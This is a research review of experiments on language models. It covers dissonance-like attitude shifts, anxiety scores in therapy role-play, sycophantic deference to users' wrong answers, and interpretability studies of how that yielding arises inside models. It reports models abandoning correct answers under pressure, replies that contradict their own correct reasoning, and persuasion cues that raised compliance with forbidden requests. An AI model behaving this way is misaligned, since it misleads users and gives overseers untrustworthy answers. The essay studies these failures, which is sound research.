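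The reply also presents new data that, according to Lehr and colleagues, invalidate the critics' claim about the evidence. To answer the point about authorship, the data would have to show that the ratings move more after the model's own essay than after an identical essay by someone else. Even then, the difference might come from the essay's place in the transcript, which is how Huang and Zhang's planted verdicts worked. An experimenter would therefore also need to insert a stranger's essay where the model's own answer normally appears. If that essay had the full effect, its position alone would be enough to explain the result.

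### What the offer of choice rules out

The second study rules out the simplest version of the text view, that the ratings just follow the tone of the essay. Lehr and colleagues also considered whether the model wrote better essays when it had a choice and was then more persuaded by them. To test this, they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin for clarity, favourability and how satisfying a like-minded reader would find the argument. Adjusting for these ratings barely reduced the effect of choice, from 0.563 to 0.528. When the model had a choice, its hostile essays were slightly milder, but it rated Putin more harshly after writing them. This is good evidence that something in the prompts, not the essays, made the difference.

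The study doesn't show that GPT-4o was responding to being given a choice. Lehr and colleagues write that they held everything else in the prompts constant, but the wording they published differs in several other ways. When they offered a choice, they also gave a reason for wanting one side and ended by asking for an essay arguing that Putin was "either a good or a bad leader". When they gave an order, they gave no such reason, named the required side three times, and ended with "I insist". GPT-4o might have answered a polite request differently from a brusque demand even if neither had mentioned choosing. To separate the effect of choice from that of tone, an experimenter could add a brusque offer of free choice and a polite order that includes a reason.

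Results from the essay on the normal distribution give a small hint that incidental wording affected the ratings. The prompts for that essay used the same language of choosing or insisting, but contained no position on Putin for the model to stay consistent with. The model still rated him about 0.1 standard deviations higher after the choice version. A difference of that size could easily be chance, but if it is real, dissonance can't explain it.

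Even if better-matched prompts gave the same result, it would not show that the model has a self. Lehr and colleagues argue that if choice changes how strongly an agent's opinions shift, the agent must exist, at least as a point of reference. Theories of dissonance use the self to explain why choice matters to people, but the Wharton researchers' explanation from training text would work here without one. People in that text presumably defend what they volunteered to say more often than what someone made them say, and a model that had learned this would give more extreme ratings after a "free" choice.

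Lehr and colleagues come close to this explanation when they call the behaviour "emergent mimicry" and suggest that language alone is enough to transmit it. The two sides therefore disagree less about the cause than the titles of their papers suggest. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether mimicry that reacts to choice should be called a functional self. A further experiment on GPT-4o's ratings could show how closely the mimicry follows the human pattern, but it probably couldn't settle that question.

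### Anxiety scores and the therapist's manner

Questionnaires about feelings raise a similar difficulty. Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave a language model an anxiety questionnaire after distressing stories. Scores could rise after such a story because the model's psychological state had changed, or because the story had filled the context with the kind of language the questionnaire asks about. An experimenter could test this by asking the model to complete the form as the story's narrator, or as a stranger who had never heard the story. If the stranger's score rose as much as the model's own, the story's language would account for the increase.

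*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025), a University of Luxembourg study, provides more evidence on this point. The researchers told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were therapy clients, asked them questions written for human clients, and then gave them standard psychological tests. The models described their training as a chaotic childhood, correction as punishment and safety testing as betrayal. Claude refused the role and said that it had no feelings to report. The Week's *Can AI feel distress?* (2026), which covered the first version of the study, reported the researchers' argument that chatbots hold "internalised narratives" about themselves. The July 2026 version adds 525 controlled sessions and makes no claim about consciousness or suffering, so whether such talk bears on a model's welfare is a separate question.

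In 100 of those sessions, Khadangi and colleagues varied only the interviewer's manner and ended each one with the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety test scored from 0 to 21. In people, a score of 10 to 14 indicates moderate anxiety, and 15 or higher indicates severe anxiety.

| Interviewer's manner | Average score | Sessions scoring 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy, restating each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
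| Neutral | 0.04 | none |
| Declining to discuss feelings | 0.00 | none |

The same questions produced scores indicating clinical levels of anxiety or none at all, depending on how the interviewer had been talking. The models named the test correctly in every session, so recognising it can't explain the differences. The average excludes one session with the interviewer who declined to discuss feelings, because the model refused to answer the items.

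Other results in the study make it hard to argue, as a therapist might, that warmth helped the models admit to feelings they would otherwise hide. In an earlier experiment, Gemini expressed far fewer of the distress-related themes the researchers counted when the interviewer was warm, and the average across all the models also fell slightly. One version of ChatGPT scored the maximum of 80 on a worry questionnaire when the questions came one at a time, but 16 when they came in a single message, so neither score looks like a report of a stable level of worry. When ChatGPT received a complete test, it often identified the test and then gave answers near the healthy end of the scale.

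### Whether the role supplied the answers

Khadangi and colleagues argue that role-play can't be the whole explanation. They think the models have a stable tendency to describe themselves in terms of training, evaluation and constraint, which they call an alignment conflict schema. When they asked every question in a fresh chat, the themes appeared about as often as in a continuous conversation, with an average of 2.33 in the first answer either way. The themes became more frequent as a continuous conversation went on, but the models did not need a long conversation to develop a distressed character.

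When the researchers also banned technical words about training, the share of answers containing those words fell from 17.1% to 1.1%, while the share mentioning shame stayed at a little over 40%. When they moved the questions into a performance review, with no therapist or client, the total number of themes stayed about the same or rose somewhat.

These results show that the topics are stable, but they provide less evidence about the distress. Many of the recurring topics are facts about these products. Developers trained them, evaluate them and limit what they may say, so a model asked about its strengths and weaknesses has good reason to mention all three in any setting. The emotional content depended much more on the setting. Emotional themes fell from 1.78 per answer with a warm interviewer to 0.40 with a neutral one, while factual themes about training and constraint rose from 1.99 to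 2.54. The most likely explanation is that the models drew the topics from what they had learned about themselves and expressed suffering because of the role they were playing.

The questions also contributed to the themes in the answers. Khadangi and colleagues stress that no prompt described training as traumatic. But the question that drew the most themes, an average of 4.5 per answer, asked how the model related to "the people who evaluate or rely on you", so the question itself introduced one of the themes the researchers counted, pressure from evaluation.

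In another test, the researchers interrupted the conversation to tell the models that their account was wrong and that nobody had trained them through punishment. The themes did not become less frequent. Khadangi and colleagues treat this as a sign of persistence, though they acknowledge that the correction repeated words such as "punishment" and "training". The earlier answers also remained in the context. A program that only continued the text in front of it could have behaved the same way.

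### Evidence that would count against this view

Supporters of the text view can attribute any result to the wording after the event, because everything these experimenters do to a model reaches it as text. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object that critics who call language models "just" next-token predictors rarely specify which capacity the models lack. Predicting tokens is the model's task, but that description leaves open how the model does it, and some of its computations might track who has committed to what. The text view is therefore useful only if its supporters say which results would count against it.

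An effect that survived rewording would count against this view. In the Putin study, the main result about choice comes from one wording of the offer of choice and one wording of the order for each kind of essay. If twenty wordings of each, matched for politeness and length, nearly always produced the same difference, an accident of phrasing would be a poor explanation. The GAD-7 results already do poorly on a similar test, since changing the interviewer's manner could take the score from moderate anxiety to zero.

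Agreement between models would also help, because accidental sensitivities should differ between programs with different training. Lehr told Dolan that he didn't know whether the effect of choice would appear in models other than GPT-4o. *AI Through the Human Lens* (Kundu and Goswami, 2025) tested several models for cognitive dissonance and found that they contradicted themselves. This doesn't settle Lehr's question, because a model can contradict itself without its opinion shifting further after a free choice. Even if the models did agree, they could all have learned the same pattern from similar human writing.

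The best evidence for a psychological explanation would be results that dissonance theory predicts and that would otherwise be surprising. Dissonance should arise only when an action conflicts with an attitude. In the third pilot, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership style at only 2.9 out of 7 after writing the unrelated essay, and at 2.0 after being ordered to write a hostile one. The hostile essay conflicted little with the already low rating, yet the rating still fell, as the text view predicts. The memory problem makes this pilot a weak test, and some rival psychological theories, in which people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, could also explain the result.

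A more demanding test would offer a model either a small or a large reward for its essay and check whether the small one produced the bigger shift. In 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith found that people paid one dollar to describe a dull task as enjoyable later rated it more highly than people paid twenty, presumably because the smaller sum gave them less of an excuse for saying something they didn't believe. If the model were responding only to the essay's tone, there would be no reason to expect this pattern. But many textbooks describe the 1959 experiment, and a model may have learned the result, so the test would need an unfamiliar setting or a less famous prediction.

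## The view that chatbots have learned to defer to users

Most of the experiments described so far vary how a user tries to persuade a model, for instance with flattery, a famous name or an offer of choice. According to a third view, the method matters much less than the fact that the user disagrees. On this view, training has made models tend to adopt the user's stated position, and adding a claim of expertise or an emotional appeal makes little difference. If so, "I'm pretty sure it's X" should work about as well as "everyone I've asked says it's X". How often a model gives way should then depend mainly on the question, especially on whether the model can check the answer itself.

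### Eight models and thirteen kinds of pressure

The most direct test is Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues' *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026). In September 2026 they tested one model from each of eight developers: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.5. They switched reasoning off and sent no hidden developer instructions.

The test had 200 questions, with 50 each on common facts, reasoning problems, open questions and mental health. Every conversation had four turns. The user first asked the question without giving an opinion, then pushed one answer in each of the next three turns. If the question had a right answer, the user pushed a wrong one. The user's wording was fixed and grew more direct, from saying they were "pretty sure" of the answer to asking the model to confirm it plainly.

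In the control condition, called plain repetition, the user sent only these three pushes. In the other twelve, the user added one or two sentences before each push but kept the push itself word for word the same. Eight of the additions were fallacies, such as claiming expertise or saying that the model had already agreed, and four expressed feelings. Most additions came in three wordings, so the result did not depend on a single phrase.

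Yang and colleagues counted a model as adopting the pushed answer if it endorsed that answer in its fourth reply but not in its first. Two judge models labelled all the replies, and the main analysis used only those on which they agreed (95.7% to 98.4%, depending on the model tested). Three people checked a sample of 120 replies without seeing the judges' labels, and their majority matched the judges on 118.

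### How little the tactics added

| What the user added to the push | Adopted the pushed answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain repetition) | 15.0% | |
| Everyone else agrees | 17.4% | +2.4 |
| The user has already acted on the answer | 16.5% | +1.5 |
| The user is an expert | 15.9% | +0.9 |
| Despair throughout | 14.9% | −0.1 |
| Anxiety turning to relief | 13.6% | −1.4 |
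| The model agreed earlier (false) | 13.1% | −1.9 |
| Joy throughout | 12.8% | −2.2 |
| Expertise and an ultimatum together | 11.7% | −3.3 |
| Joy turning to despair | 11.6% | −3.4 |
| The answer is already established | 10.4% | −4.6 |
| It must be true, because too much depends on it | 9.2% | −5.8 |
| Agree, or you don't care about helping | 9.1% | −5.9 |

Adoption averaged 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotional appeals, both lower than with plain repetition. When Yang and colleagues compared results for the same model and question, fallacies lowered adoption by 3.6 points and emotional appeals by 3.2, and neither drop is likely to be due to chance.

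The averages support the deference view, but they obscure differences between tactics. An ultimatum cut adoption by about two-fifths, so wording can have a substantial effect. In the experiment, no addition made a push much more effective, and several made it less effective. The three additions that did better than plain repetition resemble principles from the Wharton study (social proof, commitment and authority), although in that study the model made the commitment. With only about 1,430 conversations per condition, and assuming they were independent, a rise of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance, but a fall of 5.9 points is unlikely to be.

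Yang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict adoption, and measured how much worse it predicted when they left out one factor at a time. They used McFadden's R², which is 0 when a model predicts no better than the overall average. The score was 0.523 with every factor included. It fell by 0.485 when they left out the type of question, by 0.139 when they left out which language model was answering, and by 0.009 when they left out the tactic.

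The last figure probably understates the role of tactics. The analysis grouped the thirteen conditions into only three classes (plain, fallacy and emotion), so it ignored the gap between 17.4% and 9.1% within the fallacy class. Importance scores also depend on how widely the experimenter varies each factor. The questions ranged from the capital of France to contested policy and personal choices, while the tactics differed only by a sentence or two before an identical push.

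The timing of a push mattered more than the tactic used. Of the 2,453 adoptions, 84.0% first appeared after the first push, 9.3% after the second and 6.6% after the third. The label "plain repetition" is a little misleading, since most of the effect came from a user stating an answer once.

### Which questions models gave way on

The table below shows the adoption rate for each main type of question, pooled over all thirteen conditions, along with the lowest and highest rates among the eight models. The pooled rate for equations was calculated from each model's results.

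| Type of question | All eight models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Common and clinical facts | 1.3% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| Logic puzzles, easy to check | 6.4% | 0.0% to 20.0% |
| Systems of equations | 6.4% | 0.0% to 15.0% |
| Logic puzzles, hard to check | 29.7% | 10.5% to 57.8% |
| Quantities nobody knows | 8.0% | 0.0% to 35.6% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% | 0.4% to 51.4% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% | 38.6% to 99.5% |

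The logic puzzles are the most careful test of whether chatbots yield because a claim is hard to check. Each puzzle gives clues about people in a row of houses and asks, for instance, who owns which pet. Yang and colleagues measure how hard a claim is to check by the smallest number of clues that together rule it out, which a solver program computes exactly. In one puzzle with five clues, the user insists that the Swede's colour is red, and a single clue refutes this by giving the colour as white. Another claim in the same puzzle, that the Dane owns the dog, takes four clues to refute.

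The experiment used twelve puzzles, each with an easy-to-check question and a hard-to-check one. All eight models adopted the wrong answer more often on the hard-to-check question, by 7.3 to 43.1 percentage points. The pooled rate was 6.4% when one clue was enough to refute the wrong answer and 48.0% when it took 12 or 16. Both questions in a pair came with the same clues, so puzzle length can't explain the gap between them.

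A model that gives way on a hard puzzle might be abandoning an answer it can work out, which Yang and colleagues call flipping, or it might have no reliable answer and follow the user because the user sounds sure, which they call deference. To tell the two apart, they measured how often the model solved the same puzzle before any pressure, using its first replies in the other twelve conditions. On hard-to-check puzzles, models adopted the user's answer in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%) when they usually solved the puzzle, and in 114 of 321 (35.5%) when they usually failed it.

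A correct first answer did little to stop a model from adopting the user's answer if the model had been right by luck. Models that correctly answered a puzzle they usually failed then adopted the user's answer in 38.6% of conversations, about as often as models that had been wrong from the start (34.7%). Huang and Zhang found a similar weakness in planted moral verdicts. Adding the model's own reasons to the verdict reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by only 3.1 points on average.

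Other experiments also link yielding to uncertainty. In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), up to 50% of initially wrong answers had changed by the fourth turn, compared with about 10% of initially right ones. Huang and Zhang asked for each moral verdict 21 times before applying any pressure. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved verdicts by 39.7 points more on accounts where the model's answers had been clearly divided than on accounts where all 21 had agreed. But uncertainty can't explain all of the yielding, because Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts still moved by 17.5 points on accounts where its answers had been unanimous. There were so many of these accounts that they produced about half of the total effect in the three models that an opposing opinion moved most.

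Personal choices had the highest rate of adoption, but they are the weakest evidence of deference. In one question, the user asks whether to wind down with a warm bath or a slow walk, then says a bath seems better. That preference is a good reason to recommend the bath, so a model that agrees isn't simply giving in to pressure. Only 25 of the 200 questions were about personal choices, but the results for the individual models imply that they accounted for about 1,310 of the 2,453 adoptions, more than half. They also affect the finding about timing, because nearly all adoptions on personal choices came at the first push, compared with roughly two-thirds on all the other questions together.

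The results on unknown quantities and contested policies are evidence against a single, general tendency to defer. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed an invented figure in 35.6% of conversations about things nobody has measured, but took the user's side on contested policies in only 2.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 never endorsed an invented figure. DeepSeek V4 Flash took the user's side on policy in 51.4% of conversations, and Grok 4.3 in 0.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute such differences to guardrails, their term for rules a model learned in training, such as staying neutral in politics or not asserting falsehoods. They inferred these rules from the models' behaviour and did not examine the training, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

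### What maximum reasoning changed

Yang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna again with reasoning at its highest setting. If models yield on hard puzzles because they can't check the answer, they should stop yielding once they can solve the puzzles. Before any pressure, Sonnet 5 solved all the hard-to-check questions it answered, compared with 69.9% without reasoning, and Luna solved 98.1%, compared with 24.4%. The rate at which the models adopted the user's answer on these questions fell to zero, from 19.2% for Sonnet 5 and 12.5% for Luna. Across all the puzzles and equations, neither model ended with the user's answer in any of nearly 1,200 conversations.

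Those figures may overstate Sonnet 5's improvement because some of its replies on 14 questions, mostly the largest puzzles and systems of equations, exceeded the length limit and were left out. Among conversations completed in both settings, its adoption rate fell by 7.8 points instead of 19.2.

Luna's rate without reasoning probably understates how often it yields. The model had adopted the wrong answer by its fourth reply in 12.5% of conversations about hard-to-check questions, but it did so at some point in 59.8%. When the eight models dropped the user's answer on questions with a right answer, they returned to the right one only 23% of the time.

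Reasoning had less consistent effects when there was no answer to verify. On personal choices, Sonnet 5's rate of agreement fell from 44.2% to 25.2% with reasoning, while Luna's stayed at about 90%. Reasoning therefore seems to keep a model from deferring to users mainly by letting it solve the problem, but the evidence comes from only two models.

### Earlier studies of repetition and argument

In an earlier study, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, Jordan Rodriguez, Marvin Slepian and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested how seven models respond when a user keeps repeating false statements. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were already old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Kelley reports in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* that GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation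 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics, as the deference view predicts if models have less to check such claims against.

Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement during a conversation. The researchers call this reverberation and treat it as a defect that makes models unsafe for critical decisions. It is weak evidence that repetition makes a model more likely to accept a statement, because a model with a fixed chance of accepting it each time would alternate too. The finding that DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest to persuade is also doubtful because, according to Kelley, it was mostly due to sarcastic replies that could not be reliably interpreted.

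An audit using films and books had less reassuring results on factual questions than Yang and colleagues' study. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes how researchers had models write true and false statements about 2,000 popular titles, verify them, and respond again after a nudge from the user. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time, while Claude resisted best. Plot details are harder to recall than capital cities, so the low 1.3% figure for common facts probably doesn't hold for all facts.

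Older results on fallacies seem to contradict the newer ones. In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (2023), an opponent using fallacies convinced GPT-4 in 56% of debates, and one using sound logic in 37%. Models may have improved since then, but the 2023 experiment also compared fallacies with logical arguments, while the 2026 experiment compared them with plain insistence. Both results could be true if fallacies work better than logic but no better than insistence.

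*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) provides some direct evidence for that ordering. Casual assertion persuaded models most often overall among the kinds of rebuttal it compared. Argument quality still made a difference, since successful rebuttals were better reasoned than the answers they replaced, but on average by only 0.89 points on a 25-point scale. Assertion was also a poor way to correct errors. After subtracting the right answers lost, it corrected 17.1% of answers, compared with 24.6% when the model judged the disagreement.

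### Where deference comes from

If models have learned to defer, they should have started at some point in training. Huang and Cai followed open models through training and measured deference by keeping a planted moral verdict fixed while changing which verdict the user favoured. When OLMo-3 7B had finished pretraining (learning to predict text), its probability of answering "wrong" was on average 84 percentage points higher if the user said "wrong" instead of "acceptable".

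A model could produce that result just by echoing the last verdict it read. To guard against this, Huang and Cai also used negated versions, in which the user says that an action was "not acceptable" or "not wrong". A model that merely echoed the word would move towards the user's opinion in the plain versions and away from it in the negated ones. These shifts would cancel out in the average, so echoing can't account for the 84 points.

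An earlier, partly trained stage of the same model flipped 46% of the time after a neutral remark. This means that it almost ignored the verdict it had supposedly given, though the rate is easy to misread as extreme instability. Huang and Cai planted the verdicts instead of using the model's own answers, and they planted both verdicts on every account, so a model that completely ignored the planted verdict would flip 50% of the time.

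An opposing opinion added 24 points to the flip rate at that stage. The developers then began adding examples of instructions and responses to the training text, and within 2,000 training steps this increase had grown to 59 points. Over the same period, the model's response to an opinion given with the question, before the model had answered, barely changed. The model seems to have learned a pattern specific to conversation, namely what an assistant tends to say when a user objects.

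Deference appeared at different stages in other models. K2-Horizon 3.7B already deferred at the earliest stage that Huang and Cai could measure. Apertus v1 8B yielded little throughout pretraining, although its text also included instructions, so instruction data alone doesn't reliably produce deference. The effect of an opposing opinion on Apertus rose from 10 to 27 points only when its developers fine-tuned it on example responses. Developers change several things at once between stages, so these comparisons can show when yielding appeared but not which change caused it.

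Later training had a clearer effect on which accounts made a model yield. Hermes 3 and Meta's Llama assistant started from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and Cai gave both an account by someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. An opposing opinion raised the chance of a flipped verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model. They also listed the 20% of accounts on which another model, Tülu-3 70B, yielded most. Results from the version just before its final stage of training identified 90% of that list, while results from a different assistant built on the same base identified 50%.

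Even where later training did not create deference, it largely determined which questions models defer on. That fits how widely models differ on policy questions and unknown quantities.

Huang and Cai cite an anonymous 2026 study that limits how far this account extends. It found that pretrained models seldom gave up their own correct answers after a bare challenge, whereas fine-tuned models did. Both findings can be true, because a model may abandon a verdict that someone else planted more easily than an answer it produced itself. Until someone tests both kinds of answer on the same checkpoints, the claim that deference originates early is well supported only for planted answers.

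### Whether the wording matters

The Wharton study and Yang and colleagues measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the Wharton study, persuasion principles raised compliance with forbidden requests from 35.3% to 51.3%. Yang and colleagues measured whether eight models adopted an answer. A claim of expertise might bear on whether someone should receive dangerous information, since experts sometimes have a legitimate need for it, but it has no bearing on the answer to a puzzle about which house the Dane lives in.

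The controls differ even more. In the Wharton study, the control user made the request without the persuasion principle. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the control user confidently stated an answer and then pushed it twice more. The Wharton study therefore measures the effect of adding a tactic to a plain request, while the Yang study measures what a tactic adds to existing pressure. If stating a position is enough to trigger whatever deference a model has, a tactic could have a large effect in the first design and none in the second. Neither study can settle this, because the Wharton study has no user who simply asks again after a refusal, and the Yang study has no user who makes a neutral remark.

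The questions in the study of eight models also made an effect harder to detect. More than a third of the conversations in the table of question types concerned facts on which models almost never gave way, and another tenth concerned personal choices on which several models nearly always agreed with the user. In either case, a tactic could do little to raise adoption. The Wharton researchers, by contrast, used only borderline requests.

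Studies sometimes test the same tactic in ways that aren't really equivalent. In the Wharton test of commitment, the model had carried out a related request before the main one. In the closest condition in the study by Yang and colleagues, the user claims that the model agreed earlier, but the transcript given to the model shows that it didn't. If the false claim fails, that is little evidence about the effect of a real earlier agreement.

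Experiments on disagreement also show that some kinds of wording matter a good deal. Huang and Zhang found that asserting the opposite verdict tended to move different models than merely disputing the model's own verdict did. The same pattern appeared when they reworded all their remarks and tried them on 80 new moral accounts. Aamir and Bin Adil tested two small models. A claim of authority overturned fewer correct answers than bare doubt in one, and fewer than an emotional appeal in the other. Averages over many models can hide opposite effects like these. Yang and colleagues allowed for differences in how models respond to fallacies or emotional appeals as a class, but not in how they respond to each tactic.

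The evidence on answers to questions favours a limited version of the deference view. Once a user has confidently stated an answer, persuasive framing adds little, and whether the model can check the answer matters far more. Nobody has yet shown that insistence alone explains the effect of the persuasion principles on compliance with forbidden requests.

### One experiment for both

One experiment could test both claims on the same models, using two sets of items: questions with right answers, and harmless requests that the models usually but not always decline, such as a request to insult the user. Researchers would first run each item without pressure and keep mostly those with intermediate rates of correct answers or refusals. They would also keep some that the models always answer correctly or always refuse, to see whether any kind of pressure changes those responses.

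Each conversation would begin with a fixed transcript in which the model has answered the question correctly or declined the request. In the next turn, the user would either push, by insisting on a wrong answer or repeating the request, or ask for a final reply without taking a position. The same turn would also include either a persuasive cue or a neutral sentence of the same length. The table shows invented results for a claim of expertise, as the percentage of replies in which the model gives way.

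| | No push | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 10% | 40% |
| Claim of expertise | 20% | 41% |

In this example, the claim adds 10 points by itself and 1 point on top of a push. The odds ratios are 2.25 and 1.04, so the difference isn't just a result of starting from different percentages. If both questions and requests showed this pattern, the Wharton researchers would be right that cues work, and Yang and colleagues would be right that cues add almost nothing to insistence. If the claim added 10 points or more for requests, both with and without a push, but not for questions, the findings would conflict because the studies measured different outcomes, and the deference view would not extend to refusals.

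Researchers would need to test many wordings of each cue to rule out effects that come from one particular phrasing. They should also run every condition with reasoning on and off, since the two studies differed in this too.

Social proof is difficult to fit into this design, because telling a chatbot that everyone believes an answer already pushes it toward that answer. The nearest substitute is to say that most people agree with the user on some other matter. To detect a 2-point rise from a 15% baseline four times out of five, the experiment would also need a little over 5,000 independent conversations in each condition, more than three times as many as Yang and colleagues had. Using the same items in every condition would lower that number, but the researchers would still need several hundred different items to draw conclusions about questions and requests in general.

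## Whether a changed answer is a changed belief, and when yielding is right

People sometimes publicly agree with a group while privately disagreeing. Counting changed answers doesn't show whether a person or a model has done this or has really changed its mind. If training has taught a model to defer, it might work out the right answer and then give the user's answer instead. But the model may no longer contain a contrary answer if the user's words only alter the text it continues.

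"Belief" can only have a modest meaning here, because a conversation doesn't alter a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A new chat starts from the same knowledge as before. Within a conversation, only the computation that produces the next reply can change. A user's disagreement might alter that computation from an early stage or only at the last step.

### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

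Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, compared a reasoning model's answers with its traces, the deliberation it writes before each reply. They asked Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, 700 general-knowledge questions and challenged each answer eight times, using doubt, emotional appeals, claims of expertise or consensus, dismissal and suggested wrong answers. A judge model, which was not shown the question or the right answer, then read each trace and identified the answer the trace reached.

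Li and colleagues distinguish two failures. In faithful collapse, the reasoning trace and the answer are both wrong. In unfaithful capitulation, the trace still reaches the right answer, but the reply gives a wrong one. In one example of the second failure, the question was where tonsillar tissue is found, and the right option was between two folds in the throat. After the user asked "Are you sure?", the trace again ended with that option, but the reply gave "all three sites".

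The table shows when each initially correct answer first became wrong. MMLU-Pro is a set of harder exam questions, most with ten options.

| Questions | Reasoning | First flips | Trace still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 67 | 34 (50.7%) |
| General knowledge | Off | 179 | 23 (12.8%) |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 40 | 20 (50.0%) |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 82 | 12 (14.6%) |

With reasoning on, about half the flips were unfaithful capitulation. Most of the rest were presumably faithful collapse, although some traces may have reached no clear conclusion. The share of flips with a correct trace was 55.1% when the model answered the general-knowledge questions without a list of options, and 32% on school arithmetic, where there were only 25 flips. Li and colleagues suggest that the trace and the answer are less likely to differ in arithmetic because the answer is the last step of the reasoning.

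They conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer, but the counts support a less worrying interpretation. On general knowledge, turning reasoning on raised the number of flips with a correct trace (unfaithful capitulation) from 23 to 34, but cut the other flips from 156 to 33. Unfaithful capitulation makes up half of the total mainly because reasoning prevented most of the other flips. The comparison is also slightly unequal, since a model with reasoning off has no separate trace to contradict its answer.

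The labels make some of the traces look more conclusive than they were. GPT-4o, acting as a second judge, found the same answer in 86 of 100 traces from unfaithful capitulations, a different answer in 1, and no clear conclusion in 13.

Li and colleagues also read the model's probabilities for each answer letter immediately after the trace. In unfaithful capitulations, the right letter was the most probable in 84% of cases, and its average probability was 0.82. They infer that something overrides the right answer while the model writes its reply. Chance may account for part of this, because a model that gives the right letter a probability of 0.82 will still produce a wrong one about 18 times in 100, and these figures come only from runs in which it did. But the mismatches were concentrated where the user had named a wrong letter, which chance wouldn't explain. Sampling many replies from the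 same trace would show how much chance and the override each contribute.

On general knowledge questions, having the model rewrite its answer to fix the mismatch with its trace did harm in 56% of cases and helped in 13%. Traces written under pressure also discuss the user's wrong answer, and the model often adopted it in the rewrite.

### What a stated opinion changes inside a model

A trace is also text the model writes, and it may not describe the computation behind the answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined that computation directly in three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Such models process text in a series of layers, each with components called attention heads that carry information from one position in the text to another.

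The researchers used science and medical questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user named a wrong option. They ran each question with and without the user's opinion, copied the model's internal state at one layer from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and checked whether the model then answered correctly. If it did, the state at that layer had helped to cause the error.

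In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, copying began to restore the right answer at around layer 12, but the model's internal state didn't clearly favour any answer until after layer 16. The user's opinion therefore arrived before the model had retrieved an answer. In later layers, the attention heads that normally retrieve the right answer retrieved the user's instead. When Chen and colleagues switched off a small set of the early heads, most of the yielding disappeared, while accuracy on questions without an opinion barely fell. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

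The opinion changed which answer the model retrieved, so this is different from a model that settles on the right answer and then misreports it. The right answer was still recoverable, though, because it returned when the researchers removed a few attention heads. The models had to answer without deliberating, so the result doesn't conflict with the correct traces that Li and colleagues found. A larger model that reasons first may fail at a different point.

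The early heads did more than copy a word. In one version, the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element", and eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. This is evidence against the simplest form of the text view, in which a model repeats the last answer it has read.

When the user expressed doubt without suggesting another answer, only four of the ten heads were the same. Several of the heads that mattered only in this case carried the model's original right answer, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress it. Their copying experiment shows that these heads help cause the change, but the suppression is inferred from the information they carry. Separate mechanisms for opinions and doubt would help explain Huang and Zhang's finding that models that resisted one kind of remark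 did not necessarily resist the other.

### The search for a single direction

If yielding had one simple internal pattern, developers could monitor it and perhaps remove it. Aamir and Bin Adil searched for one in two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of episodes. Just before a model replies, its internal state at a given layer is a list of numbers (1,536 in this Qwen model). A direction is a fixed set of weights that turns the list into one score. A useful "capitulation direction" would give higher scores before the model gave in than before it kept its answer.

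The researchers measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen flip scores higher than a randomly chosen case in which the model held firm. Random guessing would give 0.5. An early attempt on 52 episodes reached 0.81, but this is weak evidence because the calculation used far more numbers than episodes, and some set of weights will then separate almost any two groups. On questions the researchers had kept out of the calculation, the figure fell to 0.53.

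With more data, the best results were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the preset minimum of 0.70 for a usable direction. The same procedure detected perfectly whether the user had pushed back at all, so it could find a strong signal.

Despite this failure, something inside the models may still change when they yield. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for only one direction at one position in the text, and the change may lie elsewhere or take a more complicated form. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that simple classifiers detected sycophancy in Gemma-3 with up to 99.6% accuracy, and that the signal in the attention heads was concentrated in a small subset of them. According to Aamir and Bin Adil, changing those heads altered the model's behaviour, while pushing its overall state along a direction worked poorly. This fits Chen and colleagues' results.

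Researchers may be able to read a signal in a model that has no effect on its answer. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), removing the attention head whose focus shifted most under sycophantic conditions barely changed the output. A classifier's accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what causes an answer than an experiment that changes a component and measures the result.

### Emotional wording

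*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence of this kind on emotion. Researchers at Anthropic, the model's developer, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal states for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all of them. The result for each emotion is a vector, a direction like the one Aamir and Bin Adil were looking for.

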